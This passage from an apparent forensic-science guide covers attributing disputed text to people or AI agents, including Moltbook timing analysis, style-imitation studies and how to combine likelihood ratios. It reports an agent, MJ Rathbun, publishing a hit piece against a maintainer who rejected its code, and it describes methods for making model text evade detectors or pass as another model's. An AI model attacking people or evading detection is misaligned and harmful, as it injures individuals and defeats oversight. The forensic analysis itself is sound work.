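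It is also hard to tell from these scores whether the human or the model wrote first. The EditLens score fell by 0.33 on average when people edited machine-written texts, and rose by 0.38 when a model edited human texts. If machine text starts at 1 and human text at 0, the edited texts would typically score 0.67 and 0.38, respectively. But the drop after human editing had a standard deviation of about 0.30, so a score of 0.5 could easily have come from a text of either kind.

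### Why "percent AI" has no single meaning

Calling a post "30% AI" might refer to the share of its words in machine-written passages, the share of a draft that a model changed, or just a detector's score. Even two measures of editing can give very different results. If a person drafts "The mayor did not take the money" and a model deletes "not", a count of changed words would show a small edit, while a comparison of meaning would show that the model reversed the claim.

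Shan and colleagues' edit ratio is the number of words added, removed or replaced, divided by the length of the longer version. Here it is one in seven, or 14%. MixDetect's labels cover only the words that remain, all of which are the person's, so the correct answer under that system is 0%. Yet the model has turned a denial into an accusation. If it had written "City hall's leader never accepted any cash", the edit ratio would be 100%, although the claim would still be the person's.

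Bao and colleagues make a related point with a formula:

overall editing = share of words edited × average strength of those edits.

The figure MixDetect estimates is 0.2 whether a model lightly edits 80% of the words, with an average strength of 0.25, or completely replaces 20% of them. It also doesn't match how much editing a user asked for. As the share of the wording that researchers told models to edit rose from 1% to 75%, MixDetect's average estimate rose only from 0.04 to 0.18.

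An examiner should therefore state what any percentage measures and give a separate finding for the disputed sentence. If an earlier draft exists, comparing it with the final text is much better than estimating the changes from the final text alone. The examiner still needs records to show who made each change.

### Looking for human direction in posting times

Moltbook opened in late January 2026, and posts about machine consciousness, a crustacean-themed religion and hostility to humans soon attracted worldwide attention. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) used posting times to investigate whether people were behind these posts, because a model's wording reveals little about how closely a person directed it.

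Li cites two good reasons for suspicion. The security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the site's claimed 1.5 million agents, and 404 Media reported that a security hole let people post directly as any agent.

Moltbook's agents ran on OpenClaw, free software that wakes an agent on a schedule known as its heartbeat. Moltbook's instructions set a minimum of four hours between checks of the site. At each check, the agent reads what is new and decides whether to post. Li reasoned that an agent left alone would post at fairly even intervals, whereas a person who prompted it at odd moments would break the rhythm. The measure is the coefficient of variation:

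coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ mean gap.

Li classed agents with a value below 0.5 as autonomous, those above 1.0 as human-influenced, and the rest as ambiguous. Two invented agents that each post five times in 16 hours show the difference.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Posting times | 00:00, 04:00, 07:00, 12:00, 16:00 | 00:00, 01:00, 02:00, 15:00, 16:00 |
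| Gaps in hours | 4, 3, 5, 4 | 1, 1, 13, 1 |
| Mean gap | 4 | 4 |
| Standard deviation | 0.82 | 6 |
| Coefficient of variation | 0.20 | 1.5 |
| Li's class | Autonomous | Human-influenced |

Li collected 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments by 55,932 agents over 14 days, but used only the posts for this measure, because agents often comment in response to others. Only 9,838 agents had the required five or more posts. Of these, 15.3% counted as autonomous, 29.9% as ambiguous and 54.8% as human-influenced. The human-influenced agents make up just under 10% of all the agents, since most had posted too little to classify.

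Li also traced six popular themes to their first known posts. Three came from accounts that posted irregularly, one from an account whose timing was ambiguous, and two from accounts whose timing could not be classified. Li stresses that no theme came from a clearly autonomous agent, but this is very weak evidence that people started the themes. If the four classifiable accounts were drawn at random from all classifiable agents, the chance that none would be autonomous is 0.847⁴, or about 51%.

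### Does irregular timing mean a person was involved?

Li compared the timing classes with two other possible signs of human influence. One was wording, such as advertising or a report that a task was complete. The other was the owner's X account, including its number of followers and whether its name looked automatically generated. Neither was significantly associated with timing, so neither supports the timing classes. Li interprets the lack of association as evidence that the signals capture different kinds of influence, which may be true. Irregular posters did dominate several clusters of near-identical spam, but this is modest support at best, because software can produce spam without a person's prompting.

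Li's main check used a shutdown in early February, after which every agent needed new login credentials. In the first six hours after the site returned, 87.7% of those posting were irregular posters, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concludes that people came back first. This conflicts with Li's explanation elsewhere that the share of autonomous agents was high on 3 to 6 February because they needed no manual setup and so resumed before people did. If all agents needed new credentials, an early return mainly suggests an attentive owner, who may or may not have told the agent what to write.

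The shutdown could also have distorted the measure. Suppose an agent posts exactly every four hours, ten times before the shutdown and ten times after it, with a 44-hour gap between. The coefficient of variation of the gaps between its posts is 1.5, so the agent would count as human-influenced. Li describes removing gaps shorter than a second but no correction for the shutdown. The shutdown's length is also uncertain, because Li says it lasted 44 hours but gives start and end times almost 68 hours apart.

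Agents have many other reasons to post irregularly. *Autoreflection* (2026), which examines three early Moltbook agents, agrees with Li that regular timing is a meaningful sign of automation. But it warns that irregular timing does not prove that a person wrote the posts, since other causes include replies to mentions, failed requests that the software retries, and laptops that shut down. Agents can also choose not to post. If an agent checks the site at regular intervals and posts with probability p each time, independently of earlier checks, then

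coefficient of variation = √(1 − p).

An agent that posts at half its checks has an expected value of 0.71, which is in the ambiguous range. An agent would have to post at more than three-quarters of its checks to fall below 0.5. The method therefore partly measures how often an agent chooses to post when it checks.

In at least one case, researchers knew the schedule because they had set it. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) describes Moltbook agents that ran every 20 minutes rather than every four hours. The researchers sometimes restarted sessions by hand and changed the frequency, which would make the timing less regular even if nobody told the agents what to say.

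*Autoreflection* says of timing, "Regularity can be dispositive; irregularity, only evidential." This is fair as a test of whether software posted a text, but regular timing doesn't show who decided what the text says. A person can write ten posts and schedule them four hours apart, and an agent's owner can decide what it will say without interrupting it. According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), Moltbook agents take their beliefs, personality and posting rules from files that people write.

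Li's data include mechanical timing that points to human control. Four accounts produced 32% of the comments in the first part of the study, with a median gap of 12 seconds when they commented on the same post. Li attributes all four to one person running a script, but their comments were more varied than usual, so there may have been several operators.

The underlying difficulty is that nobody knows what part humans played in most accounts. Li acknowledges this and adds that errors may remain because the work was done quickly. Cha and Kim (2026), who studied Moltbook posts from April and May in *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community*, could not verify that every account was non-human or tell whether a few prolific accounts had simply received prompts that favoured certain topics.

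An examiner cannot turn the coefficient of variation of an account's posting intervals into a likelihood ratio without cases where the human's role is known. A proper test would run many agents on similar software, have people direct some of them and leave others alone, and include scheduled human posts, outages and replies. Until someone does that, posting times are useful mainly for finding accounts to examine more closely.

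### The MJ Rathbun case

In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a popular Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request because the project requires contributions to involve a human who understands the code. The agent's account then published a post of about 1,100 words that accused him of prejudice and insecurity. Shambaugh responded on The Shamblog with *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), the first of four posts about the incident.

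Shambaugh first wrote that a human had probably not told the agent to do this. In his next post, he called it "entirely possible" that one had, either directly or through the file that defined the agent's personality. OpenClaw calls this file SOUL.md, and both the operator and the agent can edit it.

With a reader's help, Shambaugh then assembled the account's activity on GitHub, the site that hosts the code. He reported in *Forensics and More Fallout*, on The Shamblog, that the account had been active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The attack appeared eight hours into that period.

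The 59-hour run of activity is strong evidence against one person doing everything by hand. It does not help decide whether the operator ordered the attack, because an agent given one instruction on the first night would have produced the same run. The likelihood ratio for that question is therefore close to 1. Shambaugh later made much the same point in an interview, the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, saying that someone could have steered the agent for part of the time but not all of it.

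He also looked at the hours when the account was most active, which might have hinted at the operator's time zone. But much of the activity was in response to other people, so the pattern probably reflected when American users were awake. An examiner who repeats this analysis should separate replies from actions the agent started on its own.

### The operator's account

About six days after the attack, the operator came forward anonymously. Shambaugh published the account in *The Operator Came Forward*, also on The Shamblog. The operator described a "social experiment" in which the agent would find and fix bugs in scientific software and blog about its work. The operator reported supervising it mostly through replies of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me", and denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication.

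The denial includes the sentence "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", which appears to contain a damaging mistake. The surrounding sentences suggest that a "not" is missing, but in a lawsuit someone would have to ask whether it is.

The statement was on the agent's blog, which is good evidence that its writer controlled the account. It had spelling errors and curly apostrophes, whereas the agent's posts used straight ones. Shambaugh inferred that a person had written it in a word processor. That seems likely, but the contents could still be false, because an operator who had ordered the attack would also have a reason to deny it. If every innocent operator who came forward would deny ordering it, and 80% of guilty ones would too, the denial would have a likelihood ratio of only 1.25 in favor of innocence.

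The operator also published the SOUL.md file. Its instructions to the agent were to have strong opinions, "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech", but also not to be an asshole. The agent had posted a matching copy without the last few lines. The match is weak evidence that the published file is authentic because the operator controlled the blog where both copies appeared.

It is also unclear who wrote the file. Shambaugh thought that "Your a scientific programming God!" sounded human and that other lines sounded like a model. The operator did not know when the two combative lines were added. If the operator wrote them, the attack was a foreseeable result of the instructions, even without a specific order. If the agent added them, the operator's part was mainly a failure to supervise.

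Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person had pretended to be an agent. These are his own judgements, and he was the target of the attack. For the third possibility, he cited Li's study as showing that people posing as bots produced 54% of Moltbook activity. But Li's figure is the share of classifiable agents with irregular posting times, and it includes real agents that people may have prompted.

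Shambaugh thinks it more likely that the agent acted on its own than that someone directed the attack, and some evidence supports him. The agent later apologised and made no other attacks, which would be odd if someone were using it to cause trouble. It also wrote in a comment that it received corrective guidance only after the attack. But in the same comment it claimed to have deployed itself, so Shambaugh advised against relying on the comment. The public evidence does not prove who operated the agent, which model wrote the attack or what private instructions, if any, the agent had.

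An investigator could settle most of this with three records: the operator's messages to the agent, dated versions of SOUL.md, and the transcript of the session that produced the post. The operator said the agent had switched between models from several providers so that no company could see everything it did. But the provider that served the model that wrote the attack would still have received the model's input, which probably included the version of SOUL.md in use at the time and any recent order from the operator. The investigator would have to identify that provider and request the record before the provider deleted it.

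## Testing for disguised or imitated style

Shambaugh also allowed that a person might have pretended to be the agent. Comparisons of style usually assume that nobody is pretending, but a writer who expects an investigation may try to mislead the examiner. Obfuscation hides the true source of a text, as when an employee rewrites a leaked memo so that it no longer sounds like them. Imitation makes a text seem to come from a particular false source, such as a colleague or another company's model. Both can involve style transfer, which is rewriting a text to read as if another writer or model had produced it, without changing its meaning.

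Imitation is a more serious risk in court than obfuscation because it can incriminate an innocent person. When imitation succeeds, the examiner finds a good match with somebody who had nothing to do with the text. *Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings* (2019) accordingly treats it as an attack on the imitated author. Successful obfuscation produces a poor match with the real writer, so investigators have to rely on logs and other records.

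Several murderers have written messages posing as their victims. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (Zeng and Nini, 2026) describes the case of Jamie Starbuck, who killed his wife Debbie in 2012 and then emailed her family and friends in her name for almost three years. He had noticed that she often used semicolons and copied the habit, but forensic linguists could still tell the two apart because he used them for a different grammatical purpose. Cases like this may make imitation look harder than it is, because successful imitations are rarely discovered.

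### When people change their own style

In *Adversarial Stylometry* (2012), Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt tested how well untrained people could disguise their writing style or imitate someone else's. They recruited 45 people online and collected about 6,500 words of existing formal writing from each. The participants then wrote about 500 words describing their neighbourhood while trying to hide their style. After reading 2,500 words of Cormac McCarthy's novel *The Road*, they also wrote an account of their day in his style. The whole task took about an hour on average.

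The researchers then tested whether three attribution methods could identify the writer from lists of 5 to 40 candidates. On the disguised passages, two did no better than guessing, and only the third, which measured 557 features of style, stayed above chance. When the researchers added McCarthy to the candidates, the methods attributed up to 67% of the imitations to him. The 557-feature method generally made this mistake about half as often as the others. McCarthy's style is unusually distinctive, so an ordinary person may be harder to imitate.

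Disguised style can also lead an examiner to blame an innocent candidate if the examiner must choose from a fixed list. Brennan and colleagues noticed that the methods often attributed disguised passages to the same few candidates. Many participants disguised their style with shorter sentences and simpler words, so a candidate who naturally writes that way may be especially likely to be wrongly identified.

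A later replication suggests that the original experiment exaggerated the effect of disguise. Brennan and colleagues had compared the disguised passages with the participants' existing documents, in which recurring topics made each writer easier to identify. In *Reproduction and Replication of an Adversarial Stylometry Experiment*, Wang, Juola and Riddell (2022) added the missing control group by randomly assigning people to write normally, hide their style or imitate McCarthy, all on the same topic. With ten candidates, attribution accuracy was about 40% for normal essays and about 20% for either kind of disguise. Each group had only 17 to 27 writers, so these figures are rough.

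### How software changes measured style

Paraphrasing software replaces some of the writer's choices of words and grammar with its own. Fine-tuning changes a model's probabilities so that it writes more like the new training texts. Developers can also train a model to evade a detector by rewarding text that the detector scores as human. The model then loses the traits that the detector measures but may keep others.

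A few changes can be enough to shift an attribution. Brennan and colleagues cite a 2006 study of the Federalist Papers, a set of 18th-century political essays, in which 14 changes per 1,000 words moved the attribution from James Madison to Alexander Hamilton. The researchers in the 2006 study changed the measurements rather than the text, so a real rewrite might need more changes.

Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2025), in *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints*, tested what happens when language models are trained to evade a detector. On Reddit comments, Fast-DetectGPT had an AUROC of only 0.65 before this training and 0.35 afterwards, meaning it usually rated a machine's comment as more human than a person's. The AUROC of StyleDetect, which compares a text's style with 100 samples of machine writing, fell only from 0.97 to 0.96. Training against StyleDetect itself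 lowered its AUROC no further.

TinyStyler, a program that rewrites text to imitate a given author's style, lowered the AUROC of one detector, StyleDetect, from 0.98 to 0.87 but raised that of another, Binoculars, from 0.79 to 0.92. An examiner who uses different kinds of detectors is therefore harder to fool than one who uses several of the same kind.

Rivera Soto and colleagues then built a rewriter that copies a particular person's style while avoiding detection. It evaded all nine detectors they tried on single texts, but averaging a detector's scores over several texts made the machine writing detectable again. Five texts were enough for blogs, while Reddit comments were still hard to detect with up to 50. The researchers had trained the rewriter on Reddit comments.

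### Imitating a person from a few samples

Most imitators would probably just give a chatbot some of the target's writing. Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Catch Me If You Can?*, using the writing of 400 everyday writers. They gave six models five samples of each person's writing and a summary of another text by the same person, and asked them to write that text in the person's style. A verification model then judged whether the result and the original had the same author.

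| Kind of text | Judged to be by the same author, with samples | The same, without samples |
|---|---|---|
| News | 95% to 97% | 93% to 94% |
| Emails | 96% to 97% | 85% to 86% |
| Forum posts | 50% to 66% | 49% to 57% |
| Blogs | 17% to 21% | 8% to 10% |

A model given only a summary, with no writing samples, still passed as the author of most news articles and emails, so the verification model must have relied heavily on subject matter or genre. On blogs, providing samples roughly doubled the success rate, but it remained low. Using ten samples made little difference, and the detector GPTZero still identified most of the imitations as machine-written.

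Zeng and Nini used methods designed for forensic work, including LambdaG, which compares grammar after masking topic words. They had GPT-4o rewrite emails, text messages and tweets in the style of particular people, then calculated likelihood ratios with six methods. Most of the ratios favoured an author other than the person imitated, although AdHominem's were often close to neutral. More elaborate prompts did not consistently improve the imitations.

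Some methods rejected the imitations more reliably than they rejected genuine texts by other people. On emails, the embedding method LUAR rejected imitations at a 69% higher rate. LambdaG did slightly worse on imitations than on genuine texts. The imitations had a more varied vocabulary than the target's own writing, and Zeng and Nini suggest that LUAR may partly be detecting machine text. If so, it might also reject a message that a suspect wrote and then had a chatbot polish. An examiner should test for that error before treating a rejection as evidence of innocence.

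Newer models did not do much better. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) tested six models that were available in January 2026. For each of 100 Amazon reviewers, they gave every model about 2,100 words of the reviewer's writing and asked for a review of a different kind of product. An imitation succeeded if its LUAR embedding was close enough to those of the reviewer's real texts to pass as the same author's. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 32.5% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 2.5% and Grok 4.1 Fast 1.5%. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 never succeeded.

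Much of Gemini's success came from copying. When given a simple prompt, it wrote reviews containing 743 sentences identical to ones in the samples, and telling it not to copy reduced the number only to 690. The researchers found only 58 identical sentences when they compared two sets of each reviewer's own texts. Success rates would probably be lower for typical reviewers, because the researchers picked the 100 reviewers with the most consistent styles, and consistent writers were easier to imitate for five of the six models.

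These rates may not hold for newer models. Mikros cites a study of Japanese texts in which OpenAI's o1 wrote more like people than the earlier GPT-4o did.

### Training a model on an author's books

Fine-tuning can hide machine authorship from detectors much more effectively than prompting. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 authors and had the models write passages of up to 450 words. Pangram flagged 97% of passages from models that had only received instructions and examples, but 3% of those from the fine-tuned models. GPTZero flagged 91% and 0%, respectively. Neither detector flagged any of the human passages.

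If Pangram doesn't flag a disputed passage, the odds that a machine wrote it fall by a factor of about 33 when the suspected machine is a prompted model, but by only 3% when it is a fine-tuned model. Newer versions of Pangram may do better, but an examiner would need to test them on fine-tuned models before relying on a negative result.

The fine-tuned models also copied style convincingly. Readers with graduate training in creative writing judged the models' passages more faithful to the author than imitations by trained human writers about 74% of the time. But Chakrabarty and colleagues did not test the passages with forensic author comparison. A passage can persuade a reader and still get the author's grammar habits wrong, as Starbuck's emails did.

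The median cost was only $81 per author, so money is not much of an obstacle, but the supply of text may be. At the prices the researchers assumed, even the lowest cost, $25, implies nearly a million tokens of training text, hundreds of times as much as Gupta and Ishihara gave their models. Few private people have published that much.

### Why the results differ

The studies disagree less than they seem to, because the imitators had different resources and the researchers used different tests.

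| Study | What the imitator had | Who or what judged the text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and Nini | Samples in a prompt | Six author-comparison methods | Mostly rejected |
| Gupta and Ishihara | About 2,100 words in a prompt | One author-comparison method | 0% to 32.5% accepted |
| Chakrabarty and colleagues | Complete works, with fine-tuning | AI detectors and readers | 0% to 3% flagged, and readers usually preferred the imitation |
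| Rivera Soto and colleagues | 16 samples and a specially trained rewriter | AI detectors | Evaded detection on single texts |

Evading an AI detector is easier than passing an author comparison, because the text can resemble any human writing rather than one person's. The two studies that report the most successful evasion tested it against AI detectors. A determined attacker can also defeat author comparison, however. Gupta and Ishihara cite work by Alperin and colleagues (2025), in which more strategic attacks with open models succeeded up to 92% of the time at hiding an author and up to 78% at impersonating one.

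A casual imitation of a private person with only a few public posts will probably fail a good forensic comparison. An examiner should be much more careful if the suspect has published a lot and has an enemy with technical skills. Public agents are also vulnerable to imitation, since anyone forging a post by the German wiki's agents would have about 18,000 samples to learn from. None of these studies tested that kind of imitation.

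### Making one model write like another

Modarres and colleagues asked how well a model can still be identified after its text is shortened, partly rewritten or paraphrased. These changes aren't meant to imitate any particular model, but someone who wants to blame a particular company has to make another model's text look like it came from that company's model.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting*, tested whether rewriting could make one model's text pass as another's, using summaries by Gemini, Claude, Grok and GPT. Their classifiers identified the right model for 85.9% of unaltered summaries. After rewriting, the classifiers attributed 60.8% of summaries to the wrong model the researchers had chosen, and 70.2% when the summaries were of news articles. The rewriter had no access to these classifiers. The best existing rewriting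 tool achieved 33.1%.

If the errors on unaltered summaries were evenly spread, about 4.7% of each model's texts would be attributed to each of the other models. An attribution to GPT would then have a likelihood ratio of 85.9 ÷ 4.7, or about 18, for GPT over Claude. If the alternative is that someone rewrote a Claude text to look like GPT's, the ratio is only 85.9 ÷ 60.8, or about 1.4.

There is little evidence on this question. Yuan and colleagues tested only summaries, and their results varied by target and subject. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (2026) examines a related fraud, in which a service tunes a weak model to pass as a stronger one when customers test it. Neither study involved notes written by agents, so nobody can reliably say how often an attempt to forge a wiki post would succeed.

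### Checks for disguise

An examiner should give more weight to features that an imitator is unlikely to notice or control. Brennan and colleagues' participants mostly changed sentence length, word length, and their use of pronouns, adjectives and verbs, so those are poor features to rely on if a writer may have been disguising their style. The grammatical role of a punctuation mark is better, as the Starbuck case shows. Spelling errors can also survive automatic rewriting. When Wang, Juola and Riddell translated essays into German and back, one writer's "optomistic" came through unchanged. But a model that has seen a target's misspellings may reproduce them, so an error found in the target's public writing is weaker evidence than one found only in private messages.

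The examiner should also search the suspect's known writing for sentences that recur in the disputed text. People repeat themselves, so shared sentences suggest copying only if there are far more of them than the suspect's own texts share with each other. Comparing vocabulary may reveal an imitation that copied no sentences. If the disputed text uses many more different words than the suspect's texts of the same length and kind, a model may have written it.

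If there are many posts, the examiner can check whether the style stays consistent across them. An imitator may take care over an important accusation but not over the quick replies that follow it. Inconsistency can also have innocent causes, such as a shared account or a change of genre, so the examiner needs to know how much the suspect's own posts vary.

Software can test for disguise directly. At 28C3, a hacker conference in Berlin in 2011, Brennan's group reported up to 86% accuracy in detecting deliberately altered style. If the error rate were the same for disguised and normal writing, a positive result would have a likelihood ratio of about 6 for disguise over normal writing. It would not show who had altered the style, or why. The test also predates modern chatbots, so its accuracy may not carry over to text they have rewritten.

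The most useful check is to run the whole method on deliberate imitations. The examiner gives people and current models the writing that a real imitator could have obtained, asks them to imitate the suspect in texts like the disputed one, and counts how many imitations the method accepts as the suspect's own. The examiner must not use these imitations to set up the method. The test needs many imitations, because even if the method rejects all of 30, the true acceptance rate could still be as high as 10%.

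The report should give the detector's error rates under attack alongside its ordinary ones. In *Stress-testing Machine Generated Text Detection* (2025), at a false-positive rate of 5%, the classifier MAGE caught 99% of ordinary machine texts but less than 20% of texts from models trained to change their style. The likelihood ratio for a flag therefore falls from about 20 to less than 4. The false-negative rate rises from 1% to over 80%, so the absence of a flag goes from strong evidence of a human author to almost no evidence.

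### Adding an imitator to the alternative explanation

An examiner who compares a disputed post with a suspect's writing usually takes the alternative author to be someone writing in their own style. If that person may have been imitating the suspect, a match becomes more probable under the alternative, and the likelihood ratio falls:

likelihood ratio = h ÷ [(1 − q) × f + q × s].

Here h is the chance that the method finds a match if the suspect wrote the post, and f is the chance that it finds one if another person wrote it in their normal style. If the suspect didn't write the post, q is the chance that the writer was imitating the suspect, and s is the chance that an imitation succeeds.

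Suppose that h is 90% and f is 1%. Without an imitator, the likelihood ratio for a match is 90. The table shows the ratio with an imitator at three success rates: Claude Opus 4.5's and Gemini 3 Pro's in Gupta and Ishihara's test, and the highest that Alperin and colleagues reported. These rates come from different methods, so the ratios are only illustrations.

| Probability of imitation if someone else wrote it | 2.5% of imitations succeed | 32.5% succeed | 78% succeed |
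|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 10% | 78 | 22 | 10 |
| 50% | 51 | 5.4 | 2.3 |
| 100% | 36 | 2.8 | 1.2 |

A match in style remains fairly strong evidence if imitations rarely succeed, even when the alternative author is a known imitator. But if imitations often succeed, a 10% chance of imitation removes most of the match's value as evidence.

The text alone seldom shows how probable imitation was. That depends on whether anyone had a motive to blame the suspect, enough of the suspect's writing to copy, and the skill to copy it. A guilty writer can also falsely claim to have been imitated, so the possibility of imitation should not count for much by itself. The examiner can report two likelihood ratios, one comparing the suspect with an ordinary writer and the other comparing the suspect with an imitator, and leave the court to decide from the other evidence how likely an imitator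 is.

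## Combining the evidence into one conclusion

An examiner may have a detector's flag, a match in style and a server log, and a court will want to know what they prove together. Multiplying their likelihood ratios is valid only if every ratio compares the same two explanations and the findings are independent of one another, and often these conditions aren't met.

### Stating the two explanations

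Suppose a 350-word wiki post accuses a town official of taking bribes, and the official's lawyers suspect an agent run by company X. "Model M produced the wording" and "a regular contributor to the wiki wrote it without using a language model" are better explanations to compare than "the agent wrote it" and "the agent did not write it". "The agent did not write it" is too broad because it covers a local resident, another company's agent and a hoaxer, and the findings have a different probability for each.

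The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI) calls such explanations propositions in its 2015 *Guideline for Evaluative Reporting in Forensic Science*. It requires at least one pair that cannot both be true, and warns that a bare denial, such as "he has nothing to do with it", may inflate the ratio. The pair need not cover every possibility, so both propositions can be false, for example if a different model wrote the post.

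Before seeing any results, the examiner should settle on the two explanations to compare and estimate how probable each possible result would be under each one. This makes it harder to switch to an easier question if the results are disappointing. *Forensic science activities* (2026), the Forensic Science Regulator's guidance for England and Wales, advises that if a suspect offers no account, the examiner should adopt a plausible alternative, label it as the examiner's own and offer to revise the evaluation later.

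### Why a ratio for the model is not a ratio for the operator

The same guidance separates questions by level. Which model produced the wording is a source question, and whether company X's agent posted it is an activity question. The court decides whether X is liable for libel. An expert may combine results only if they address the same issue and the same pair of explanations.

Suppose a style test matches 90% of M's texts and 1.8% of other models' texts, a ratio of 50 for M. Company X runs its agents only on M. If another operator's agent made the post, there is a 30% chance that it ran on M too. For X over another operator, the style match then has a likelihood ratio of

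0.90 ÷ (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.018) = 3.2.

Even a perfect test for M could not raise this ratio above 1 ÷ 0.30, or 3.3, because 30% of other operators use the same model. If a server log has a ratio of 40 for X over another operator, multiplying it by 3.2 gives a combined ratio of about 127, which is correct if the log and the style match are independent. Multiplying it by 50 gives 2,000, which does not measure the evidence for either claim.

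ENFSI describes a similar mistake with DNA evidence. A suspect may agree that the DNA on his hands is the victim's but say it came from ordinary social contact. A huge likelihood ratio for whose DNA it is could then be mistaken for proof of the alleged assault. In the same way, proof that M wrote the post could be mistaken for proof against a company that openly uses M.

Diagramming the links between findings can help. De Koeijer, Sjerps and colleagues (2020), in *Combining evidence in complex cases*, propose diagrams that distinguish serial from parallel evidence. In the wiki case, the style match is evidence about the operator only through what it indicates about the model, whereas the log is direct evidence about the operator.

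### When ratios can be multiplied

In the first pair of explanations, either M or a human contributor wrote the text. In an illustrative test, a detector flags 75% of M's texts and 1.5% of contributors' texts, a ratio of 50. A style comparison finds a match in 80% of M's texts and 4% of contributors' texts, a ratio of 20. Multiplying the two ratios gives 1,000.

That would be right only if, among texts from each source, flagged texts were no more likely than others to match in style. Suppose the examiner finds both results together in 60% of M's texts and 0.5% of contributors' texts. The true joint ratio is then 60 ÷ 0.5, or 120.

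The difference comes entirely from the contributors. If the tests were independent, both results would occur together in only 0.06% of their texts. But the tests read the same features, so a contributor who writes tidy, formulaic prose tends to set off both. The general rule is

joint ratio = ratio for the first finding × ratio for the second finding, given the first.

Among flagged texts, the style comparison matches 80% of those M wrote and a third of those the contributors wrote. The second finding therefore multiplies the ratio by 2.4 rather than 20.

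| Result | M's texts | Contributors' texts | True joint ratio | Ratio from multiplying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag and match | 60% | 0.5% | 120 | 1,000 |
| Flag only | 15% | 1.0% | 15 | 10 |
| Match only | 20% | 3.5% | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Neither | 5% | 95% | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Multiplying the tests' ratios causes the largest error when the tests agree, which is also when a party most wants to cite both. The table also shows why ENFSI wants examiners to include every result, not just those that match. An examiner who ran both tests and whose only positive result was a flag should report a ratio of 15, not 50.

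A further test of the same text may add little. In the Japanese blog study, Ghatpande and colleagues scored their results with Cllr, a penalty for misleading likelihood ratios. Fusing their best measure of style with a second lowered Cllr from 0.471 to 0.443, and fusing all five measures lowered it only to 0.441.

Findings from different sources, such as the wording and a login record, are more likely to be independent, but one alternative can still explain several of them at once. For example, the names, addresses and model use on DSEWiki could all have come from an outside customer. If one in 200 of the other possible posters is a hoaxer who would copy an agent's name, phrases and timing together, the combined likelihood ratio for those clues cannot exceed 200.

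When nobody has measured how often two findings occur together, it is usually safer for the examiner to report the stronger ratio alone, mention the other finding, and warn the court not to multiply the two ratios. *Combining multiple pieces of evidence using a lower bound for the LR* (2018) points out that reporting each ratio separately loses the information about dependence and leaves the hardest step to the court.

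### How the size of the study limits the claim

The rule of thumb for a test that has made no errors comes from a short calculation. If the true error rate is p, the chance of no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3,

upper limit ≈ 3 ÷ n.

If a test makes no errors in 300 trials, the upper limit on its error rate is 1%, which caps the likelihood ratio at about 100. Supporting a ratio of 1,000 would take about 3,000 trials without an error.

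A rate estimated from only a few errors is similarly uncertain. If the 0.5% in the example came from five of 1,000 contributors' texts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 1.05%, so the joint ratio could be anywhere from about 57 to 300. To justify the multiplied figure of 1,000 by experiment, the examiner would need about 5,000 contributors' texts in which the two results never occurred together.

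The trials also have to be independent. If 300 texts come from 60 writers, and a writer who sets off the detector once tends to do so every time, the effective number of trials is closer to 60 and the limit is closer to 5%.

Human error also limits how high the likelihood ratio can be. If examiners match a post to the wrong session once in 1,000 cases, the ratio for a match cannot be much above 1,000, however long the matching text is. The Forensic Science Regulator considers a ratio above 1,000 for a single observation unlikely without a relevant, high-quality dataset.

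### What the standards require of a report

ENFSI requires an evaluation to be balanced, logical, robust and transparent. A balanced evaluation considers the findings under both sides' explanations. A logical one gives the probability of the findings under each explanation, not the probability that an explanation is true. A robust one can withstand cross-examination, and a transparent one lets others follow the reasoning from the case file to the conclusion.

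The report should state the explanations, the background information, the items examined, the significant findings and the conclusion. It should also warn that new information may change the evaluation. For the wiki post, the background includes the assumption that nobody imitated M. The case file must show where the probabilities came from. Published data are best, but ENFSI also accepts unpublished data and documented experience. An examiner who cannot assign a ratio should not evaluate the findings.

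The newer ISO 21043 series covers the whole forensic process in five parts. Part 4 of ISO's *Forensic sciences* (2025) deals with interpretation, whether by human judgement or by a statistical model. It requires documented methods that suit their purpose, and a recorded technical reason for any departure from them. It also recommends supporting the methods with validation studies. Part 5 sets requirements for clear, complete and impartial reports. Morrison, Elliot and colleagues (2025) explain in *A guide to ISO 21043 forensic sciences* how to meet the standard with methods calibrated and validated under casework conditions.

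The series is voluntary, according to NIST's *ISO 21043 Standards*, but European accreditation guidance now refers to it. In *A response to EA-4/23 INF:2025*, dozens of forensic experts had objected to the earlier guidance, warning that it would lead to misleading statements in court. The *addendum to response to EA-4-23* (2025) quotes the revised text, which directs forensic laboratories to Parts 4 and 5 of the series.

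Examiners may express a ratio in words as well as numbers. ENFSI gives two example sets of phrases, and the Forensic Science Regulator has another set.

| Likelihood ratio | ENFSI, as support | ENFSI, as probability of the findings | Forensic Science Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No support either way | No assistance | No more probable (up to 3) |
| 2 to 10 | Weak | Slightly more probable | Slightly more probable (from 3) |
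| 10 to 100 | Moderate | More probable | More probable |
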